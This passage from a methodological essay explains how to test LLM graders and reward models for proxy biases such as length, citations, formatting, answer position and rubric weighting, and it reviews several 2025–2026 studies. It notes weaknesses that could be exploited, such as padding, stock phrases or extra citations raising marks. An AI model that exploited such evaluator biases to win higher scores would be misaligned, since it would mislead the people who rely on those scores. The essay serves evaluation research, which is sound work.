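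On real reward models, the naive estimator found much larger effects of length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of comparing long answers with short ones. They didn't know the true effect of length in these models, so their suggestion depends on RATE's assumptions.

### When the unwanted changes don't cancel

RATE needs two assumptions. The first is that the model's unwanted changes don't depend on whether it is adding the feature or removing it. The second is that these changes affect the score by the same amount whether or not the text has the feature. More formally, if $z$ stands for everything that rewriting leaves alone and $\xi$ for everything it may alter by accident, the score is a sum of two parts:

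$$J = J_1(w, z) + J_2(\xi)$$

Under the first assumption, each rewrite draws a new $\xi$ from the same distribution. The average of $J_2$ is then the same for the rewrite and the rewrite of the rewrite, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. This leaves $J_1(1,z) - J_1(0,z)$, the effect of the feature. With a single rewrite, one of the two texts still has its original $\xi$, including any typos, so the effect of $\xi$ does not cancel.

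The first assumption can easily fail with citations. A model that adds citations may also add a sentence about each source, and may delete those sentences when it removes the citations. If the sentences are worth 3 points, RATE will overestimate the effect of the citations by 3 points. In general, if the unwanted changes are worth $a_1$ points on average when the model adds the feature and $a_0$ when it removes it, RATE's estimate is wrong by $a_1 - a_0$.

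Changes that build up with each rewrite can also bias RATE, because it compares a text that the model has rewritten twice with one that it has rewritten once. If each rewrite improves the text by one point, RATE overstates the effect by a point for texts that started with the feature and understates it by a point for the rest. The combined average is correct only if the two groups are the same size.

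The second assumption fails if, for example, an evaluator rewards citations only in polished prose. Suppose citations add 4 points to a polished essay and nothing to a clumsy one. RATE compares two polished versions, so its estimate is 4 points even if most of the students write clumsily. A maximum mark can cause a similar error, because an essay already close to it can gain little.

Some features can't sensibly be changed in some texts. When Reber and colleagues had a model change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the rewritten question asked whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". A model that has removed five references and then has to put five back may invent them. The two versions would then differ in honesty as well as in the number of references, which is another reason to use a script.

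Reber and colleagues say their proof shows only that the method can work, not that it always will. Their vowel experiment can also be used as a check, in which the experimenter deliberately links the feature to something else, such as typos, and sees whether the estimate changes. If it does, the unwanted changes aren't canceling out. The method is cheap enough to try, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

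### Padding, stock phrases and spelling errors

Walsh and Ivan's experiments show that simple edits can reveal a lot about a scoring system. Their system marks short answers about difficult situations at work or university from 1 to 5. They made several edited versions of the 545 answers and compared the new scores with the original scores. The effect size, Cohen's $d$, is roughly the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

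| Edit | Average words | Average score | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 | |
| Repeat the whole answer | 107.4 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Name the skill being tested | 61.6 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Restate the scenario | 95.7 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Add a stock phrase about being respectful | 66.0 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer and had almost no effect on the scores, which is good evidence that this system doesn't reward length for its own sake. The two larger effects aren't clearly application errors, because those edits may have changed what the answers deserved. An answer that repeats itself word for word is less clear, so a lower score may be correct. The stock phrase expresses an attitude that the test might reasonably reward, although a student could memorize it.

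Bad spelling also had little effect on the system's scores until errors were very frequent. A script replaced, deleted or inserted characters at random, with error rates from 5% to 50%. The effect was no larger than −0.11 at rates up to about 30%, at which many words are barely legible. It reached −0.25 at 35%, −0.70 at 40% and −1.28 at 50%. A 10% error rate raised scores slightly ($d$ = 0.09). Walsh and Ivan don't report regrading the unedited answers, so it is hard to tell whether effects this small are more than variation between gradings.

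Walsh and Ivan's reading-level experiment needs a comparison like RATE's because the model shortened every set of rewrites, so comparing them with the originals mixes reading level with length. Walsh and Ivan also compared two sets of rewrites with each other. One had an average US school grade level of 7.6 and the other 13.2, and both averaged between 48 and 49 words. The harder set scored slightly higher ($d$ = 0.11), so reading level had at most a small effect.

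An evaluator that ignored the answers would also pass these tests. Walsh and Ivan therefore paired each answer with the wrong question, which should lower its score. The average score fell from 3.11 to 2.38 when the new question tested the same skill, and to 1.69 when it tested a different one. Researchers who hope to find no effect should include a change like this in their experiments.

These results come from a single system, which Walsh and Ivan built for this test. Both work for the company that administers the test. The system uses GPT-5 models to identify relevant features of an answer, and a separate statistical model turns those features into a score. Padding may raise scores much more when a language model reads an essay and marks it directly.

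### Mirrored pairs, and why length needs two tests

An evaluator that chooses between two texts may favor whichever comes first. Soumik's study did not at first control for this in its test of formatting. It gave five models 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, a syntax for headings, bullet points and bold text. The Markdown answer always came first. On a scale from −1 (always choosing prose) to 1 (always choosing Markdown), the models scored between 0.76 and 0.92. However, an evaluator that always chose the first answer, regardless of formatting, would have scored 1.

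The revised version added a copy of each pair with the prose first. An evaluator that always chooses the first answer scores 1 on the original pairs and −1 on the reversed ones, so it averages 0, while one that always chooses the Markdown answer still averages 1. Across both orders, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, and GPT-4o 0.10.

If GPT-4o scored at least 0.76 with Markdown first, it must have scored −0.56 or less with prose first to average 0.10, which means it mostly chose whichever answer came first. Some of the drop may come from regrading, since the study's other results for GPT-4o also changed between versions. Soumik had tested for position bias separately and found almost none. But that test used two identical answers, which an evaluator can call a tie, so it doesn't show what the evaluator does when the answers look different.

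Randomizing the order also revealed a careless volunteer in a small check with people, who chose "Response 1" for all 30 pairs. Because Markdown and prose came first about equally often, the volunteer's votes split 14 for Markdown and 16 for prose, and Soumik could exclude them. If Markdown had always come first, the volunteer would have seemed to prefer it every time.

Length needed two kinds of pairs for a different reason. The first kind, described earlier, compared a short answer with an expanded version. The second took 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cut them off at the end of a sentence after about 40% of their length. Neither kind is enough alone:

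| What the evaluator prefers | Original or padded version | Complete or truncated version |
|---|---|---|
| Longer text | Padded | Complete |
| Shorter text | Original | Truncated |
| Better content | Original, or a tie | Complete |

An evaluator that chooses the complete answer might be judging content or just favoring longer texts, and one that chooses the original over the padded version might be penalizing filler or just favoring shorter texts. Only the two results together identify an evaluator that judges content.

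In the corrected results, all five models chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. On the expanded pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B preferred the longer version, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were close to neutral. This suggests the first three reward length, though a model wrote the expansions and may have added something useful. All five models are now old, so the test's design is more useful than the scores.

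An evaluator that grades one essay at a time can't favor an answer because it comes first or second. The lecturer should still send each version in a separate request, so that the evaluator can't compare it with one it has already graded.

### Four versions of one essay

A matched pair with sound content shows whether extra citations raise the mark, but not whether they hide mistakes. To test that, the lecturer needs a second pair with a flaw in the argument. Suppose an essay on John Stuart Mill correctly explains that he would not ban an opinion merely because it offends people. The flawed version claims that he would, and draws its conclusion from that. The lecturer makes this change first, then applies the same citation edit to both versions. None of the added citations should be attached to the altered claim, since a false reference would be a second flaw.

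Under the lecturer's rubric, the sound essay deserves 56 of the 80 content points and the flawed one 44. Each version has either 2 citations or 8. The evaluator's marks here are invented for illustration:

| Version | Correct content mark | Evaluator's content mark | Citation points | Criteria-correct score, $R$ | Intended score, $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, 2 citations | 56 | 56 | 5 | 61 | 70 |
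| Sound, 8 citations | 56 | 57 | 20 | 76 | 70 |
| Flawed, 2 citations | 44 | 45 | 5 | 49 | 55 |
| Flawed, 8 citations | 44 | 51 | 20 | 64 | 55 |

Comparing the sound and flawed versions that have 2 citations each shows whether the evaluator detects the flaw. It does, taking off 11 points where 12 would be correct. An evaluator that failed this test would have a problem unrelated to citations.

The content mark should stay the same when only the number of citations changes, but going from 2 citations to 8 adds 1 point to the sound essay and 6 to the flawed one. The extra citations therefore reduce the penalty for the flaw by 5 points, from 11 to 6. The lecturer would need to see this pattern in many essays before trusting it, because a single mark can vary by a few points.

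Comparing the sound essay with 2 citations to the flawed essay with 8 tests the rubric instead. The sound essay deserves 70 and the flawed one 55, but their criteria-correct scores are 61 and 64, so an evaluator that applied the rubric without error would still rank the flawed essay higher.

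## Varying how much the criteria reward the proxy

In the example with four versions of one essay, the evaluator took off 11 points for a flawed argument when the essay had 2 citations, but only 6 when it had 8. The evaluator may rate well-referenced essays higher whatever the rubric rewards. To find out, the lecturer needs to run it again on the same texts with a different weight on citations in the rubric.

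### One rubric, three weights

The easiest way to change only the weight is to give it a line of its own. The lecturer's rubric could read:

1. Content: give a mark from 0 to 100.
2. Citations: give 12.5 for each citation, up to 100.
3. Final mark: 80% content and 20% citations.

This version is equivalent to the old rubric, since 20% of 12.5 is 2.5 points per citation and the maximum is still 20. The other two versions change only the third line, to 100% and 0% in one and 50% and 50% in the other. The evaluator counts the citations in all three versions, even when the count adds nothing to the score.

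The content mark stays on a scale of 0 to 100, because a new scale can change the marks by itself. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, asked ten models to rate how positive or toxic sentences were. Changing the rating scale alone shifted a model's average error by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point scale.

The evaluator gives a content mark and also answers one yes-or-no question, such as whether the essay correctly states when Mill would ban an opinion. The correct answer doesn't depend on how much citations are worth, so the evaluator's answer is the easiest result to compare across the three versions.

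Two weights would be enough to detect an effect, but a third helps explain it. If errors rise between 0% and 20% and then stay level up to 50%, they probably depend on whether citations count at all rather than on how much they count.

The lecturer should run all the versions of the rubric over the same few days and in random order. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 2,377 school essays and found that upgrading a model moved the marks by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. One model also became unavailable halfway through the study. If the lecturer ran one rubric in each of three weeks, an upgrade in the second week could be mistaken for an effect of the weight.

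### Marks that should change with the weight

The final marks ought to differ a great deal between the three versions. These are the criteria-correct scores for the sound essay with 2 citations and the flawed essay with 8, which deserve 70 and 55 for their content:

| Essay | Citations worth 0% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, 2 citations | 70 | 61 | 47.5 |
| Flawed, 8 citations | 55 | 64 | 77.5 |

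If citations are worth half the mark, a perfect evaluator would score the flawed essay 30 points higher than the other essay. The flawed essay would score higher whenever citations are worth more than a sixth of the mark.

Application error, $J - R$, leaves out these changes in the correct marks, but it is still hard to compare across weights. Suppose the content mark is wrong by $a$ and the citation mark by $b$, both out of 100, and citations have weight $w$. Then:

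$$J - R = (1-w)\,a + w\,b$$

For example, an evaluator that always marks content 10 points too high and always misses one citation has $a = 10$ and $b = -12.5$. Its final mark is 10 points too high when citations are worth nothing, 5.5 too high when they are worth 20%, and 1.25 too low when they are worth 50%. It looks most accurate under the 50% rubric, which is the worst of the three, although it makes the same two mistakes under each. The experiment therefore compares content verdicts rather than final marks.

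### A control criterion

A second criterion gives the evaluator another chance to make a mistake. An evaluator that gets each of two criteria wrong 10% of the time will make at least one mistake on 19% of essays, if the mistakes are independent. Looking only at content verdicts solves this problem, because every condition has one content verdict per essay.

However, the content verdicts could get worse for reasons that have little to do with citations. Once citations count, the evaluator has a second task that matters, which might distract it. Content also counts for less, so the evaluator might check it less carefully. *Autorubric* (2026) offers a hint of this less careful checking. It compared two models' verdicts on reports by AI research systems and found that they agreed on 74% of verdicts about the least important criteria and on 81% of the rest. But the weights stayed the same in that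 comparison, and minor criteria may just be vaguer.

A control criterion deals with both possibilities. It should be about as hard to apply as the citation line, but reward something nobody would take for a sign of quality. The lecturer could use the number of sentences that begin with "The", again at 12.5 each up to 100. A script can count them, and adding references in brackets doesn't change the number. A short pilot would show whether the evaluator miscounts them about as often as it miscounts citations. If it doesn't, the lecturer should choose a harder or easier criterion. An evaluator might treat such an odd criterion differently from an ordinary one, so it is worth trying two controls.

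Both lines then appear in every rubric, and only the weights change. The error rates in this table are invented:

| Content | Citations | Control | Wrong content verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 18 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 24 |
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 13 |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 16 |

### Measuring spillover

A spillover error is a mistake about content that appears only when the proxy carries weight. Such errors can't be reliably identified one essay at a time by listing the verdicts that were right in the neutral condition and wrong when citations counted. Models sometimes change their answer when they grade the same text twice, so some verdicts would be on the list by chance. The list also leaves out verdicts that changed from wrong to right. In the invented results, 18 new mistakes might appear at a weight of 50% while 4 old ones disappear, which gives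 the net rise of 14.

It is therefore better to define spillover as a difference between error rates. Let $e_0$ be the share of wrong content verdicts in the neutral condition, $e_c(w)$ the share when citations have weight $w$, and $e_k(w)$ the share when the control has that weight. The rise in errors has two parts:

$$e_c(w) - e_0 = \big[e_k(w) - e_0\big] + \big[e_c(w) - e_k(w)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of giving weight to anything other than content. The second is the additional effect of giving that weight to citations in particular. At a weight of 50%, the first effect accounts for 6 of the 14 added mistakes and the second for 8. At 20%, the first accounts for 3 of the 8 added mistakes and the second for 5. Without the control, the lecturer would have attributed all the added mistakes to citations.

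The kind of mistake matters too. If citations raise the evaluator's rating of an essay's content, it should pass more of the flawed essays with 8 citations and perhaps fail more of the sound ones with 2. If mistakes rise equally in all four versions, its grading has probably just become less careful.

### Wording that suggests the answer

A rubric can raise the importance of citations through its wording as well as its weights. "Reward citations, which show close reading" presents citations as evidence of understanding, while "Give 12.5 for each citation" does not. If the first wording leads the evaluator to give a well-referenced essay a higher content mark, the evaluator is arguably following instructions, and the lecturer can't fairly call this an error. The question about content needs the same care, since "How clearly does the essay explain Mill's view?" assumes that the essay explains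 it.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, judge other models' answers against criteria from ResearchRubrics and from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. They then trained classifiers to predict its verdicts from the text of the criteria, without the answers. The classifiers did better than chance, and some scored above 0.8 even after a correction for unequal numbers of passes and fails.

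That isn't necessarily a fault in the evaluator. Some criteria are much harder to meet than others, so anyone could predict many of a perfect evaluator's verdicts from the criteria. Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two more tests in which they reversed either the answer or the criterion:

| What they reversed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| The answer, from one written to meet the criterion to one written to violate it | 37.7% |
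| The criterion, with answers from a Gemma model | 16.8% |
| The criterion, with answers from a Llama model | 32.2% |

They argue that every verdict should have changed, which is probably too strict. Suppose a criterion requires the answer to recommend daily aspirin, and the reversed criterion requires it to advise against daily aspirin. An answer that never mentions aspirin fails both, so its verdict should stay the same. Also, another small model wrote the reversed answers and criteria, and some may not have been correctly reversed despite a manual check. But these problems are unlikely to explain why so few verdicts changed. The results are a good reason not to use this model as an evaluator, and a weaker reason to distrust current models.

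The lecturer can use the same test. For some of the essays, the lecturer can also ask the evaluator whether the essay misstates Mill's view, and its answer should flip. The lecturer can also ask the original question without including an essay. If the evaluator still answers yes, the wording of the question is leading it to that answer.

The amount of instruction can also change the marks. In a second experiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked the same ten models whether answers to 600 very hard questions matched the official ones. More detailed prompts rarely changed how often the models were right, but they cut the share of mistakes that were wrongful passes by 28.9 percentage points. The models were right 96.5% of the time on average, so this share is based on few mistakes. The answer key also came mostly from the models' own near-unanimous verdicts, which inflates their measured accuracy.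 Still, the three versions of the rubric should be equally detailed, so that a difference in strictness isn't mistaken for an effect of the weight.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) notes earlier findings that even paraphrases with the same meaning can affect results. Sunkavalli reworded two essay rubrics and checked whether the models kept the same order from strictest to most lenient. They mostly did in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but much less so in English (0.56). A cautious lecturer would write two or three paraphrases of the whole rubric and use each at every weight, because an effect that appears with only one wording is probably caused by that wording.

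### Hiding the weights

The evaluator doesn't need to know the weights in order to grade. It can judge each criterion separately and leave the arithmetic to a script. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) gives the usual formula for rubrics made of yes-or-no criteria:

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,v_k$$

Here $v_k$ is 1 if the text meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. The evaluator gives its verdicts once, without seeing the weights, and the script can then compute the mark for any set of weights. This arrangement can't test whether seeing the weights affects the verdicts, but it is a very good baseline for measuring that effect. If the evaluator makes 10 mistakes in 100 when it can't see the weights and 24 in 100 when it can see that citations are worth half the mark, seeing the weights caused the extra mistakes.

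Removing the citation line from the rubric is a separate test. The neutral rubric includes a line giving citations no marks, and that mention may itself draw attention to them. To find out whether it does, the lecturer should compare a rubric without the line to the neutral one, not to the weighted ones.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026), a study of 21 models, suggests that many disagreements between evaluators are about how much weight each attribute deserves. The models compared 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. When two models preferred different answers overall, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. This figure excludes two models with a strong position bias and any comparison in which a model's judgment depended on the order of the answers. Agreement also varied widely between attributes. It was 91.5%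 on harmfulness but only 64.2% on factual accuracy.

Cao and colleagues then tried two ways of bringing the models' choices closer to a set of reference labels, most of them human preferences. One was to put the six most useful attributes into a rubric. The other was to leave the model alone, take its verdicts on the same six attributes, and fit the weights statistically. With $d$ standing for the model's attribute verdicts, the fitted probability that it prefers answer A is:

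$$\Pr(A \mid d) = \sigma(b + w \cdot d)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, $b$ is a constant, and $w$ holds the fitted weights. Both methods helped:

| Evaluator | No change | Rubric with six criteria | Six fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% |

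The fitted weights did better than the rubrics on three models and tied on the fourth. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the rubrics listed the six criteria without giving their weights, while the statistical method learned the weights from about 35,000 labeled pairs. The experiment shows that naming a criterion is a poor way to control its influence, but not that a model would ignore a weight stated in the rubric.

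### One criterion at a time, or all at once

Rubric authors usually try to make their criteria independent. The rules for *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that tests models on tasks combining several skills, require that the score on one criterion not depend on the others. Even when the criteria are independent, an evaluator that reads them all together may let its judgment of one affect its score on another.

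*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* states the requirement formally. If $M(c, R)[r]$ is the evaluator's verdict on criterion $r$ when it reads text $c$ with the set of criteria $R$, then for any two sets that contain $r$:

$$M(c,R)[r] = M(c,R')[r]$$

The researchers tested this in four ways. They compared judging each criterion alone with judging it in the full set, compared small sets with larger ones, shuffled the order, and added criteria from unrelated conversations. The added criteria resemble the control criterion, but none of the four tests changes a weight.

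On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, gave the same verdicts in both modes on only 36% of samples, even though repeated gradings agreed at least 98% of the time. A sample counts as a match only if every verdict on it is the same, and samples had up to ten criteria. For single verdicts, agreement was 88.7%. At that rate, about 34% of samples with nine criteria would match completely, so the 36% mostly reflects a moderate rate of change spread over many criteria. That rate is still high enough to matter in an experiment that looks for a rise of a few mistakes per hundred.

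Separate requests also reduce halo, the tendency of one overall impression to pull all of a grader's marks together. Sunkavalli found that marking each dimension of an essay in a separate request roughly halved halo. Reducing halo doesn't necessarily make marks more accurate, but in the lecturer's case it is hard to see how knowing the number of citations would help a grader mark content.

Other studies found that the choice made little difference. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) mainly tested whether even cheaper classifiers could replace inexpensive models as judges. It ran three inexpensive 2026 models both ways on nine sets of texts with human labels, and the models' answers were the same. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found that separate grading changed the scores of AI systems dramatically but largely preserved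 their ranking.

These findings are compatible, because averages and rankings can stay the same while individual verdicts change. The way the evaluator grades may not matter to someone ranking ten AI systems over hundreds of questions, but it matters to a student with one essay.

The main experiment should use the same format as the real grading, probably one request per essay with the full rubric. In a second run, the lecturer can ask the content question in a separate request that doesn't mention citations. If the spillover disappears, separate requests are an easy fix. If the evaluator still passes flawed essays because they have 8 citations, it is reacting to the citations in the text, and changing the weights won't stop it.

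### Overall verdicts that the criteria don't explain

An evaluator can also judge every criterion well and then combine the judgments badly. Feuer and colleagues proposed a measure of this called schematic adherence. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. For each request, an evaluator compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. They tested how well the five ratings predicted that verdict.

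If $o_i$ is the overall verdict on pair $i$ and $f_{ij}$ the rating on criterion $j$, the simplest model is:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i$$

A second model adds squares and products of the ratings, in case the evaluator combines them in a more complicated way. For each model, the researchers computed the share of variation in the verdicts that it explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

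Here $\hat{o}_i$ is the predicted verdict and $\bar{o}$ the average one. (This $R^2$ is unrelated to the criteria-correct score.) Schematic adherence is the higher of the two values, and what remains is unexplained. The last column shows how many of the ratings the researchers' software couldn't read, which varied between setups:

| Evaluator | Unexplained variation | Unreadable ratings |
|---|---|---|
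| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% | 8% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% | 1–3% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% | 1–5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% | 8–40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% | 13–21% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many popular evaluators don't implement their rubrics. However, all four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures don't describe current models. A low fit also doesn't necessarily mean that the evaluator departed from the rubric, because the evaluator was instructed to choose suitable weights for the criteria in each task.

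Suppose an evaluator perfectly judges half of the requests by correctness alone and the other half by style alone. If the correctness and style ratings are unrelated, no single set of weights can explain more than 50% of the variation in its verdicts, so it would look as bad as QwQ-32B despite making no mistakes.

However, this works only if the criteria often favor different answers. If correctness and style had a correlation of 0.93, fixed weights would explain 96.5% of the same evaluator's verdicts, because it would hardly matter which criterion it used. Feuer and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. If the correlations are as high for individual comparisons, changing weights can't explain much of the gap, and noise is the likelier cause. Some of the noise came from the software, which recorded unreadable ratings as "no preference", but that probably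 isn't enough to explain a figure near 90%.

A high $R^2$ would not guarantee that the evaluator based its choice on the criteria either. An evaluator that chose an answer first and then filled in five ratings to match would also have an $R^2$ close to 100%.

Stating the weights in the rubric allows a much better test. The lecturer can ask the evaluator for a final mark on each essay, then fit those marks to the evaluator's own content and citation marks to estimate the weight it gave each. The weights for content and citations should be 1 and 0 under the first rubric, 0.8 and 0.2 under the second, and 0.5 and 0.5 under the third. If the weights under the third rubric are 0.7 and 0.3, the evaluator is giving citations less weight than the rubric specifies. This is an application error even if it brings the marks closer to what the essays deserve.

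### Where small models graded like expensive ones

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, in which inexpensive and expensive models gave the same scores, seems to show the opposite. It used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, six sets of model-written answers, and six inexpensive evaluators (GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort). The expensive models were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Among the six inexpensive evaluators, replacing the two that cost most with the two cheapest changed the marks by an average of 1.9 points out of 100.

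The study then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. Agreement here is the share of variation in marks that comes from the answers and not from who graded them:

| What the evaluator had | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference to how well the small models marked. The study is therefore good evidence that they can compare an answer with a key, but it provides little evidence of whether they follow criteria. It used no human markers. It checked correctness with blank answer sheets, which always scored zero, and the official answers, which averaged 99%.

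The models' agreement on essays is less impressive. With or without the criteria, the evaluators gave all six writers' essays nearly the same mark, within 4 points. The essays may have been equally good, or the evaluators may have been unable to tell them apart.

The study also shows that an experimenter who has only a correlation can easily mistake quality for a proxy, in this case length. Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to get higher marks, with a correlation between 0.60 and 0.74. Yet Sonnet 5's answers were more than twice as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's and earned about the same average mark. The longer answers to a question probably scored higher because they covered more of what it asked for.

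### Criteria inside the model

*Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) looked for separate criteria in the internal states of 25 small models as they scored English essays. The researchers took 26 good essays and had a language model write versions of each that were worse on one criterion, such as grammar or vocabulary. Two trained raters correctly identified the altered criterion in all 104 cases. The difference between a model's average internal state on the good essays and on the versions with worse grammar gives a "direction" for grammar. The researchers could then push the model along that direction while it scored an essay to see how the score changed.

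In the two longer writing tasks, the criteria had partly distinct directions, but pushing along the direction for the flawed criterion raised the score only slightly more than pushing along the direction for another. If an essay had bad grammar, for example, a push toward better vocabulary raised its score almost as much as a push toward better grammar. The difference was 0.0074 points on a scale of 5 or 6 points, or about 2% of the effect. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models have one shared control for quality, which all the directions act on.

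A weakness of the test is that it measured only the overall score. An evaluator that marked grammar and vocabulary separately and added the marks would also give a higher total for better vocabulary, whatever the grammar was like. The score should move in the right direction only if vocabulary was already close to its maximum. That is plausible, since the original essays were good, but the researchers had no separate marks for each criterion to confirm it. They also note that human raters show halo, so the models may have learned the pattern from people.

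The models were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, and none was larger than about 10 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that larger, instruction-trained evaluators also have a single control for quality. If they do, spillover would be easy to explain, because whatever made the citations look good would also raise the content mark.

### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they asked different things of the evaluator:

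| Study | What the rubric gave the evaluator | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Feuer and colleagues | Five criteria, no weights | Its overall verdicts with its own ratings |
| *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* | Usually an official answer, often with criteria and points | Different models' marks for the same answer |
| Bagaria and colleagues | One criterion | Verdicts before and after a reversal |
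| Cao and colleagues | Six criteria, no weights | Its choices with reference labels |
| Huang and colleagues | A prompt for one overall score | Scores with and without a push to its internal state |

The most important difference is probably that the exam evaluators had an official answer. An evaluator with a key only has to check for a match, which leaves little room to apply its own weights. When it has to choose between two good answers, the result depends on how the criteria are weighted, and both studies of such choices left the weighting to the model. The exam evaluators also assigned a level to each criterion and gave no separate overall verdict, so they couldn't make the kind of mistake that schematic adherence measures. The age and size of the models also matter. The most worrying figures come from DeepSeek-R1-32B and Qwen2.5-7B, while the exam study used models from 2026.

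None of these experiments changed the stated weight of a proxy while keeping the text the same, so they don't show whether weighting citations makes an evaluator worse at judging content. They do suggest that any such effect is more likely to appear first in the content mark, which has no answer key, than in the yes-or-no question about Mill. That question has a definite answer, like most of the exam questions, and a current model may well get it right whatever weight the criteria give citations.

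## Counting errors and deciding how many gradings are needed

In a single grading, an evaluator might miscount the citations, pass a flawed argument and praise a quotation that the essay doesn't contain. As with the rule for counting citations, the lecturer should write the coding scheme before seeing any results and test it on essays that aren't part of the experiment.

### Five kinds of error

| Code | When it applies | Example |
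|---|---|---|
| Wrong count | The reported number of citations differs from the script's | The evaluator reports 7 citations in an essay that has 8 |
| Wrong content verdict | The answer to the yes-or-no question differs from the expert label | The evaluator says the essay states Mill's view correctly when it doesn't |
| Imported criterion | The explanation adds or removes marks for something the rubric doesn't mention | It takes off marks for old sources |
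| Unsupported statement | The explanation attributes something to the essay that isn't there | It praises a counterexample the essay never gives |
| Unusable output | The evaluator refuses, stops early or gives an answer the software can't read | It gives "72–75" instead of one mark |

A script can find the wrong counts, the wrong verdicts and most of the unusable outputs, but people have to look for imported criteria and unsupported statements. One grading can receive several codes. The main result is the share of content verdicts that are wrong, because spillover errors would appear there.

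The scheme also needs a rule for unusable outputs, because the way they are counted can change the result. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gave models a multiple-choice test with differently worded instructions. Across four wordings, everything related to wording explained 2.7% of the variance in the average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers broke off early. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance related to wording to 70%.

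The lecturer could allow one retry and then report the results twice, once counting unusable outputs as errors and once leaving out the affected essays. An essay that is left out has to be left out of both conditions, so that the two error rates come from the same essays.

### Errors in the explanation

An evaluator can give the right mark for a false reason, or the wrong mark after describing the essay accurately. The lecturer should count errors in the explanation separately from errors in the mark, partly because longer explanations leave more room for mistakes. If weighting citations makes the evaluator write twice as much, the number of unsupported statements might double even if no marks change.

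An evaluator's explanation is also weak evidence of what caused its mark. If it passes a flawed essay because the essay has 8 citations, the explanation is unlikely to mention them and may instead refer to the clarity of the argument. But a correct verdict with a false explanation is still worth recording, because the same reasoning could produce a wrong verdict on another essay.

Two people should code the explanations independently, in random order, without knowing whether the grading criteria gave citations any weight. Explanations often include this information ("citations count for half the mark"), so a script should first remove sentences that mention weights. After coding, the two coders can guess for each explanation whether citations carried weight. If they do much better than chance, the blinding failed.

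Simple agreement between the coders can look better than it is, because most explanations will contain no unsupported statement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose each coder finds unsupported statements in 20 of 200 explanations, with 12 explanations in common. They agree on 184 explanations, or 92%. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, so kappa is only 0.56. The coders should discuss their disagreements after calculating kappa. If a pilot gives a value this low, they should probably rewrite the definition before the main run.

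Kappa can also mislead if it is calculated on different items from raw agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 model evaluators with people on MT-Bench, a set of paired answers. Raw agreement was 79% to 85%, while kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one in three, but at that rate 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which they excluded from raw agreement and apparently included in kappa.

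### Two hundred essays, graded twice

Suppose the evaluator grades 200 different essays in the neutral condition and again with citations weighted. These are its content verdicts, with invented numbers:

| | Right with citations weighted | Wrong with citations weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the neutral condition | 154 | 22 |
| Wrong in the neutral condition | 10 | 14 |

The evaluator was wrong on 24 essays (12%) in the neutral condition and on 36 (18%) with citations weighted. The difference depends only on the essays whose result changed. With $b = 22$, $c = 10$ and $n = 200$:

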